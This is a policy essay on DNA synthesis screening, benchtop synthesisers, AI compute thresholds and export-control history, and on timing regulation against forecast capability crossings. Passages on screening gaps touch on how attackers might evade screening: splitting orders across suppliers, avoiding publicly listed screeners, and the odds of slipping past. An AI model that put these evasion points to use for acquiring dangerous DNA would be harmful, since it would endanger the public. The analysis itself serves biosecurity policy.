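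AI training has more in common with codebreaking. Computation is a large part of the cost, and a benchmark score can define the task, though less exactly than a key does. But better algorithms reduce the cost of training much faster than better hardware does. By 2015, the attack was six to nine times cheaper than Walker had forecast. If algorithms improve between threefold and tenfold a year, they make AI training cheaper by that much every one to two years, so a forecaster has to include them in the trend.

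Codebreaking and AI also differ in what an attacker gets for the money. An attacker who finds one key by brute force must pay for another search to find the next, but a trained model can be copied, so the poorest attackers may only have to wait for a richer developer to release one.

Defenders against AI-assisted hacking have something like a replacement method, because companies can fix their software. But repairs were slow during Project Glasswing, so companies may not fix it in time. For most other uses of AI that people worry about, such as help with biological weapons, there is no new standard that everyone could adopt.

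## Timing rules for DNA synthesis

Governments have no equivalent of switching to a longer encryption key, so they have mostly tried to keep dangerous DNA away from people who might misuse it. Their main tool is synthesis screening. Leading suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but as of December 2026 the United States still does not require every supplier to screen.

### What suppliers check, and what it costs them

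Before shipping an order, a supplier that screens compares the DNA with a database of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, the supplier can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

The sequence check is cheap. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that free software can check thousands of bases a second. The customer check costs more because somebody has to look up the customer's publications, employer and any sanctions. The IFP paper cites a study that put this cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical order for gene-length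 DNA costs $70 to $210, so a human check on a new customer costs 7 to 20 per cent of the price of the first order, and an AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

Checking a customer costs a supplier the same no matter how small the order is. When DNA gets cheaper, more people can afford it, and suppliers have less money from each order to pay for checks.

A supplier that skips screening can charge less or deliver faster. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warned that the market therefore favours companies that do not screen. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, treat this as a collective action problem. Everyone benefits if suppliers screen, but each supplier saves money by leaving it to the others. Many suppliers were already losing money on synthetic DNA, which made the saving more tempting.

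### Why the number of suppliers matters

Screening works only if dangerous orders pass through a company that checks them. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, of which a third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. Rules in these three places could therefore cover about 70 per cent of the companies. Shorter pieces are harder to control because up to five times as many companies make them and their purpose is less clear.

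IFP's goals for 2030 are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen and that 90 per cent can recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28 per cent chance of success. The chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts is 63 per cent, unless a supplier reports a failed attempt and the police follow it up. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them.

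The benefit therefore depends heavily on reporting and attackers not knowing where the gaps are. IFP's own model includes both factors and the chance that an attacker never tries. In that model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent adds almost no benefit, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. The exact figures are not very reliable because nobody has good data on how often screening deters people.

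Voluntary screening has left gaps. In 2017 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, estimated that its members had about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. But that figure doesn't show how many companies are outside the group, and an attacker may need only one small supplier among them. IFP says that several studies, most of them unpublished, found industry screening too weak to stop a determined buyer. IFP itself ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome, which was delivered to a shared office without any questions. A fragment is far from a virus, but the delivery shows that at least one supplier was not checking properly.

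### American rules since 2009

The US government started with advice. The Department of Health and Human Services published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in November 2009 and the final version in October 2010. Later measures gradually added legal force.

| Measure | Stated reason | Legal force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, October 2010 | Misuse of commercial DNA synthesis | Voluntary | 10½ months from the draft |
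| HHS revision, October 2023 | New techniques and benchtop machines | Voluntary | 13 years after the first guidance |
| White House framework, April 2024 | Misuse of biotechnology that uses AI | Condition of federal research funding | 18 months from executive order to planned start |
| White House policy, November 2026 | Misuse, and unfair competition from suppliers that skip safeguards | Condition of federal research funding | 29 months from executive order to full force |

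The stated reasons concern what people could do with the technology, or how suppliers compete, rather than a fall in price. In its notice of the revision in the Federal Register (2023), the government explains that laboratories can now convert one type of genetic material into another, so guidance limited to double-stranded DNA no longer made sense. It also mentions that more laboratories have benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on the premises.

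The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which came from an executive order on AI, presents screening as a way to reduce the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". Anyone who took federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. The requirement had some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool to keep customers who wanted American grants. But suppliers only had to declare that they screened, and later tests showed that some of those declarations were unreliable.

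The buying requirement, which had taken 18 months to prepare, was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that the 3 August deadline passed without a new framework. The National Institutes of Health said it would follow the 2024 version, while other organisations paused work on it until they heard more.

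The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it will take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must put every order of 50 or more bases through NIST-verified screening. Suppliers must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

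The policy is much stronger than the 2024 framework because NIST will test the screening instead of relying on suppliers' own claims. But it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them does not have to change anything. A future president could also withdraw the policy.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes biologists who welcomed it with reservations. Kevin Esvelt worries that an attacker could use several suppliers to buy pieces of DNA too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins University, notes that the policy does not apply outside the United States and that there are other ways to alter DNA. Drew Endy, of Stanford University, doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work in so little time.

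The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Buyers need such a list to comply, but it may also help attackers. IFP had warned in June that naming the companies that screen shows attackers which ones to avoid. The list will reveal little if most suppliers join, but it could undo some of the benefit of screening if few do.

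A screening condition will be fully in force four years after the October 2023 order on AI. Those four years are a fairer measure of American lead time than the 10½ months for the first guidance, because that guidance imposed no requirements.

### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

Only a law could bind every American supplier. Three gene synthesis bills introduced in 2023 and 2024 went no further. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were before Congress in November 2026. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes one bipartisan proposal, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, which would require suppliers to screen orders and customers. A California bill would set similar rules for that state alone.

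NTI wants Congress to merge the two federal bills and pass the result early in 2027. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would then have a year to issue binding rules, so the rules are unlikely before 2028. Even that date is optimistic, given what happened to the earlier bills.

Other governments are also moving from advice to law. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and IFP reports that the government made mandatory screening a priority the following year. The EU's proposed Biotech Act, which mostly aims to loosen regulation, includes a screening requirement. The act was still a proposal in August 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*. New Zealand has also introduced legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening without a treaty,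 because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. The German supplier is a small example of this.

China matters more than any of these because it has the most suppliers. IFP says that leading Chinese companies have taken significant steps but that further progress will need sustained cooperation between governments and industry.

### Benchtop machines as the next crossing

The manufacturer of a benchtop synthesiser may check who buys it, but unless the machine is connected to a screening service, nobody outside the laboratory sees what it makes. Carter's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* reports that nearly all synthetic DNA still came from central suppliers in 2023. The gap was therefore small, but it could grow if the machines improve.

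Benchtop DNA synthesizers have existed since the 1980s, but for most of that time they made pieces of fewer than 50 bases. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) found that the best one on sale made pieces of up to 120 bases and cost $292,000. Building a whole viral genome from such short pieces would have been very difficult. IFP worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to estimate when the machines would make longer pieces.

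| Event | Central date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US policy in full force for federally funded buyers | October 2027 | – |
| Rules for all US suppliers, if Congress acts early in 2027 | Early 2028 | – |
| Machine for 5,000 bases on sale | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| Machine for 10,000 bases on sale | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |

The forecasters expected the cheapest 5,000-base machine to cost about $190,000 in 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from $112,000 to $298,000. On that forecast, a group with $1 million could afford one as soon as it went on sale, while a person with $100,000 probably could not by 2030. Someone who works in a laboratory that already has a machine would not need to buy one.

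The price per base is almost no help in predicting this crossing. At the 7 to 9 cents a base that Twist charges, $190,000 would buy more than two million bases, enough for hundreds of genomes the length of poliovirus. Most customers would therefore buy a machine for speed or privacy rather than to save money, and an attacker would value the privacy most. A forecaster needs to follow the price of the machines and the length of DNA they can make, even if mail-order prices stop falling.

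The machines may arrive later than forecast. One of the forecasters was unsure how many laboratories wanted pieces of 5,000 to 10,000 bases when they could easily buy shorter ones and join them. Central suppliers can also use the same advances to improve their service. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) says practical, secure DNA synthesis outside central factories will take significant and sustained investment.

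A threshold of 5,000 bases may be the wrong one. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) says that better ways of assembling genomes from short pieces appeared during 2026, and that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. If assembly keeps improving, machines that make only short pieces could become a concern before any 5,000-base machine goes on sale.

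Until now, the only binding rules specific to benchtop DNA synthesizers have been export controls. They apply only when a machine that can make or assemble more than 1,500 bases crosses a border. The controls have not always worked. In 2021, one American manufacturer found that distributors had sold some of its products into embargoed countries. Rossa (2026), in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, points out that the controls also leave out the chemicals the machines use. That may be a missed opportunity, because if a machine works only with its manufacturer's chemicals, the manufacturer can check the customer again at every refill.

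The November 2026 policy is an attempt to act before the crossing. It requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rule should be in full force eleven months before the central forecast date for a 5,000-base machine. That margin is thin, because the forecasters gave such a machine a one-in-four chance of going on sale by August 2027.

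The policy leaves out privately funded buyers and the many machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old machines, but they don't have to. If a law for private buyers took four years from now, as the funding condition did from the 2023 order, it would arrive in late 2030, after the central dates for both kinds of machine.

There is still time to control the machines that make longer DNA easily. The forecasters expected only about 54 machines capable of synthesising 5,000 bases to be sold worldwide by 2030, few enough for governments to license every one. IFP proposed in 2024 that each model should need a security certificate before sale, and argues that building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later. Yet Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

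### Did governments do too little?

One argument that governments have acted too slowly is that they have long known about the danger of DNA synthesis. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* says the danger has been recognized since methods for building viruses from DNA were first published, more than two decades ago. The United States still left its voluntary guidance unchanged for 13 years. During that time, a team made horsepox virus from purchased DNA, and the price of synthetic genes fell steeply.

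Advocates sometimes overstate how far the price has fallen. IFP says that making poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002 and that the materials would now cost less than $1,000. The $300,000 probably includes much more than DNA, since the genome's 7,500 bases would have cost about $60,000 at Carlson's 2002 price. The fall in the cost of materials is still large, perhaps a hundredfold.

There is also a reasonable case for restraint. Prices have been nearly flat since 2020, and nobody has publicly documented an attack with a synthesised virus. The industry consortium already covered most commercial capacity. A law written in 2010 might have applied only to double-stranded DNA and needed rewriting later, while adding costs to a barely profitable industry.

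But this defence does not fit the order of events. The United States changed nothing while gene prices were falling by about a third each year, and it first attached conditions to research funding in 2024, after prices had stalled. Fear of AI seems to have mattered much more than price. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* attributes the administration's renewed interest in biosecurity in 2026 to growing fears that AI could enable biological attacks. Officials' stated reasons give little sign that they held back because they expected DNA prices to stall.

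Mandatory screening also looks worthwhile on fairly cautious assumptions. IFP cites a British analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimated £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent, or a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. That implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The estimate depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows, but the costs would outweigh the benefit only if the benefit were less than a third of the estimate.

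The evidence favours the critics, at least on customer checks and record-keeping. Both would have stayed useful as the technology changed, and governments could have required them without deciding which sequences were dangerous. No attack is known, so the delay has done no visible harm so far, but it looked reasonable partly because prices stalled, which was largely luck. Industry opposition does not explain the delay, since responsible suppliers have repeatedly asked governments to make their competitors screen too.

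## Keeping compute thresholds in step with falling costs

A DNA screening rule can apply to every order, however cheap DNA becomes. But most AI laws apply only to models above a compute threshold, which exempts small developers. The computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold covers less of the danger each year.

Suppose that a dangerous capability took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2023. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it takes 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in 2026. The requirement drops below the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.1 years, or after one year if algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. Cheaper chips do not change these figures, but they let more developers afford the computation.

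Something similar has happened with real models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which did at least as well five months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. (Both figures use the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter for each word fragment of training text.)

Meanwhile, the biggest developers spend more every year, so more of their new models exceed any fixed threshold. Regulators therefore have to lower the threshold to keep covering the original capability, or raise it to cover only the most advanced models.

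### Which supercomputers could officials still control?

The American government had a similar problem with supercomputers, which it kept from potential enemies because they help design nuclear weapons and break codes. In 1991 the United States and Japan, the main suppliers, agreed to restrict exports of machines above 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. (Mtops measure a machine's speed, whereas AI thresholds mostly count the total operations in a training run.) Ordinary products soon reached that speed. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked for a higher limit because its workstations now exceeded the existing one.

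*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the government, set out a method for choosing the limit. It argued that export controls make sense only if some important military problems need powerful computers, a hostile country is capable of working on those problems, and governments can control the machines.

Goodman and colleagues then looked for a range of limits that would satisfy all three conditions. The bottom of the range is the most powerful computer that governments can no longer control or that hostile countries already have. Small machines that many dealers sell in large numbers are hard to control, especially if users can upgrade them without the maker's help. The top of the range depends on military uses. Goodman and colleagues asked people who did this work how powerful a computer they needed at minimum. A limit above that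 level would let a foreign buyer do the same work.

In mid-1995 they put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Above the bottom, they found two groups of uses: research and development, starting at about 7,000 Mtops, and military operations such as battlefield surveillance, starting at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have met all three conditions.

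That range was narrowing from both ends. The power of uncontrollable computers rises, while the power needed for a particular task tends to fall as algorithms improve. Once the two cross, export controls can no longer keep anyone from getting a computer powerful enough for the task. This is like a cost crossing, but measured in computing power instead of money. Engineers could already design a plane like the F-22 fighter without a supercomputer, and Goodman and colleagues suspected that most other military uses had reached the same point or would by the end of the decade. They recommended updating the range at least once a year, because officials tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up.

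### How the limit rose a thousandfold

In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002. The table shows the starting level and five of those revisions.

| Date | Export limit |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |
| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, 2,000 for military buyers there |
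| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops for such countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years. Chips that double in speed every 18 months get only about 40 times faster in that time. The limit rose further partly because it had started too low and partly because machines combined many chips. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes a 1993 complaint by an industry association that users could turn mid-range workstations into supercomputers like "a Lego set".

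The auditors doubted that officials had checked which computers they could still control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence in the Stanford study that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable. The study's cut-offs were vague. For instance, the number of machines too many to track could be anything from 200 to several thousand. Goodman's team, which had about three months for the work, also did not assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, because the government had not gathered the data.

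The government loosened the controls anyway. It approved 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory also received 17 American computers illegally.

GAO and the Commerce Department disagreed about what made a computer uncontrollable. GAO found that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign makers without restrictions. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, thought this mattered little because American companies had already sold thousands of such machines around the world. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), he estimated that companies had sold thousands of machines between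 1,000 and 5,000 Mtops, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and some hundreds above that. These figures support a limit of several thousand Mtops in 1998, but hardly one far above 10,000.

In 2002 officials raised the limit before the computers used to justify the change were widely available. President Bush set it at 190,000 Mtops on the grounds that computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips would be widely available early that year, a forecast that came from the industry. Commerce officials told GAO that they had made no formal study of foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. GAO contacted the ten companies the administration had named and found that only one, Unisys, made such a computer. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one.

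Exporters benefit if officials believe that powerful machines will soon be everywhere, so a government that relies on exporters' forecasts will probably loosen its controls too early. GAO repeatedly found the government's justifications weak. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found this problem with the January 2001 threshold increase. By 2006 the government had replaced Mtops with a new measure, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the latest justification still did not fully meet the legal requirements.

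Tighter limits might still not have worked for long. The Stanford team's 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable but had become much weaker. It had become hard to find a military use that was extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and dependent on a computer that governments could still control.

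### The numbers in AI law

Lawmakers have included several ways to update thresholds in AI laws, but no government is publicly known to have changed its compute threshold while the law was in force.

| Measure | Threshold | How it can change | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Commerce Department could reset it | Revoked January 2025, never updated |
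| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission can amend it | In force, no known change |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | State agency could reset the FLOP figure from 2027 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or more if open-weight models exceed it | Rises automatically | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | New legislation, after yearly advice | In force, no known change |
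| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | New legislation | Takes effect January 2027 |

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which no publicly known model had reached. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days at full speed. The Commerce Department was supposed to update these thresholds regularly. It proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

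In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object. The Commission can also apply the duties to individual models below the threshold, which could include capable ones like DeepSeek-V3.

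The Commission has been slow to use its power to update the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but according to the National Law Review, the amendments delayed duties for other kinds of AI system and left those for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

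California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million in computing costs. The cost test reassured start-ups, but it would have covered fewer models as chips got cheaper. If performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost $67 million next year and fall below the threshold, even with no improvement in algorithms. A state agency could have lowered the FLOP threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold would only have risen with inflation.

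The bill also covered models that developers adapted from larger ones, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no cost test. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic safety information, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The FLOP count includes later training as well as the original run. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

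New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 with the same two tests as SB 1047. It would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, with a revenue test in place of the cost test. A revenue test does not weaken as computing gets cheaper, but it does not measure how dangerous a developer's model is.

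### A limit tied to open-weight models

The Biden administration also tried a threshold that would adjust automatically. Its AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. If someone had published an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit for closed models would have risen to that level. When the rule came out, the limit was still 10²⁶, since the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B had been trained with well under half of that.

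This resembles the bottom of Goodman and colleagues' range. Guarding a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But the diffusion rule had no equivalent of the top, the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The limit could have risen past that level without anyone deciding that the danger was acceptable.

Computation is also a poor way to compare open-weight and closed models, because an efficient open-weight model may match a closed one that took ten times as much computation. The limit would then be too low to reflect how far the capability had spread, and officials would keep guarding closed models no more capable than the open one. Comparing test scores would avoid this, though developers can tune their models to tests.

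On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Those objections had little to do with the adjustable limit, which has not been tested.

Even a well-designed limit of this kind stops restricting access to a capability once an open-weight model has it. Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking by late 2026, so by Goodman and colleagues' method, export limits on closed models could no longer keep that level of skill from other countries.

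### The 2026 White House framework

President Trump's next measure, an executive order in June 2026, relied on tests of what a model can do. It asked companies to share powerful new models with the government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would not disclose its contents.

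Some of the framework's contents emerged after a meeting with AI companies on 4 August. Citing people familiar with the matter, Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, as measured by benchmarks. Participation is voluntary, though industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

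The framework covers only American models and exempts those with open weights (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Chinese models therefore fall outside it. Ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model nearly as capable at hacking as April's best models. Under the framework, the government had no chance to test it before release.

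One argument for the exemption is that the government cannot make a Chinese company submit a model, and reviewing only American open-weight models might encourage users to switch to Chinese ones. Another is that American open-weight models have tended to trail the frontier. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind in December, so a review would probably have found few skills that testers had not already seen in closed models. But people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so testing it before release may be the last chance to keep a dangerous skill from spreading.

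A "state-of-the-art" test keeps up with the frontier without anyone updating a number. But the skill level that triggers a review keeps rising, even if an earlier level is still dangerous. A closed model as good at hacking as last year's best model might not qualify for review, although it could still break into an organisation that had not patched its software.

The definition is also vague enough that companies and officials could disagree about which models it covers, and outsiders cannot check. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

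### Were thresholds meant to stop the spread?

Supporters of compute thresholds say that critics misunderstand what the thresholds are for. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, has argued for using a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer attention. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Further tests can then show whether the model is dangerous. The AI laws in the table do not ban any training by smaller developers, and they were not designed to stop capabilities from spreading.

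On this view, it matters less that the compute needed for an old capability eventually falls below the threshold, because a larger developer will usually have found the capability first and warned everyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

This is a good argument for having a threshold, but not for leaving it fixed. A threshold meant to pick out frontier models has to rise as the frontier advances, or regulators will spend their time on models that are no longer unusual. The EU's threshold is arguably too low for this purpose, even though it is too high to keep covering models that match what 10²⁵ FLOP could achieve in 2023.

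A compute filter can also miss models that are dangerous without being large. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the lower threshold that the 2023 order set for biology. The filter also reveals little about improvements made after the main training run. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 in this way, and a regulator who looked only at the base model's training computation would have seen no difference between them.

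If the filter works and tests reveal a dangerous capability in a frontier model, somebody still has to estimate when smaller developers will be able to train or download something similar. The larger gap is that none of the AI laws in the table requires anyone to make that estimate, or to have defences ready by the estimated date.

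## Planning back from the crossing date

A government that knows roughly when a capability will become affordable can subtract the lead time for a rule or defence from that date to find when to start work. In the invented example, the capability costs $10 million today and its cost falls threefold a year, so under the crossing formula an actor with $100,000 can afford it in 4.2 years. If a rule takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force, officials seem to have 1.2 years before they must begin.

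That answer allows too much time. The 4.2-year figure is the middle of the forecast, so a rule timed for that date has an even chance of coming too late. The table shows how the risk grows as officials wait, using the same error bars as before (σ = 0.5 and m = 8).

| Work starts | Chance of being late with a three-year lead time | Chance of being late with a four-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | 43% |
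| In one year | 43% | 73% |
| In two years | 73% | 89% |

Four years may be the more realistic lead time for the United States, given how long the DNA screening condition is taking. A rule that takes four years has a 43 per cent chance of coming late even if work starts today.

Lead times are uncertain too. If work starts today and a rule is equally likely to take two, three or four years, the chance of being late is 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if it always takes three. The risk is higher even though the average lead time is the same, because an extra year adds far more risk than a saved year removes. The error bars are also probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond's corrections for runs of bad years and short records raise the 10 per cent to nearly 20.

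### How early should a rule be ready?

The right margin depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Let E be the cost of having a rule in force for a year before anyone needs it, and L the harm from going a year without it after the crossing. Let p be the chance that the crossing has already happened by the date when the rule is ready. Delaying that date slightly saves money at the rate E if the crossing is still to come, which has a chance of 1 − p, and does harm at the rate L if it has already happened. The two balance when

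p = E / (E + L)

A planner who thinks each year late is nine times as bad as each year early should accept a 10 per cent chance of being late.

| A late year is as bad as | Acceptable chance of being late | Rule ready in | Start, with a three-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 early year | 50% | 4.2 years | In 1.2 years |
| 3 early years | 25% | 3.5 years | In six months |
| 9 early years | 10% | 3 years | Today |
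| 19 early years | 5% | 2.75 years | Three months ago |

This formula suits defences, which still help if they arrive late. A restriction on access could lose all its value if it is slightly late. Having such a rule ready in three years instead of four cuts the chance of missing the crossing by 33 percentage points, which is worthwhile if the rule's value is more than about three times the cost of the extra year. Having it ready in two years instead of three cuts the chance by only another 10 points, so the value would have to be about ten times the cost.

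In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that premature AI regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct defensive uses and discourage an unknowable amount of research. They also warn that the fear of being late, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending. They still recommend that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think being unprepared for a dangerous capability is much worse than building the means to test for it too soon.

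### Fixed dates, indexed limits and triggers

A rule can start on a fixed date, apply above a limit that moves with some index, or start when a measured event occurs, such as a test result.

A fixed date is easy to plan for. Once browser makers set a date for rejecting SHA-1 certificates, websites knew how long they had to replace them. But the date can be wrong, as suggested by the NSA's call to retire RSA ahead of NIST's new schedule.

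With an indexed limit, officials don't have to predict a date, but they can choose the wrong index. Suppose a law covers any training run above a certain amount of computation, and that limit halves every year. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls by two-thirds each year, it will have fallen 81-fold after four years, while the limit will have fallen only 16-fold. A capability that started at the limit would then need only about a fifth of the computation at which the law applies. An index can also track the wrong thing, as the AI diffusion rule did by following the best open-weight model instead of the level of danger.

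A trigger responds to what has happened, but it may give less warning than the lead time. In the invented example, officials might decide to start work when the cost falls to $2.7 million, since the cost should take three years to fall from there to $100,000. But there is an even chance that it will fall faster. For a 90 per cent chance of three years' warning, they would have to set the trigger at about $10 million, which is today's cost, so they should already have started.

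AI tests may give even less warning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American think tank IAPS, reports a British government assessment in 2026 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight. At that rate, a trigger set at half the dangerous level would give four months' notice. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. To give even two years' notice, the trigger would have to be set six doublings below the dangerous level, at one sixty-fourth of it. A sudden jump like Claude Mythos Preview's could also take a model past the trigger and the dangerous level at once.

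Officials may not act when the trigger is reached. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that triggers prompt a reassessment, not an automatic response.

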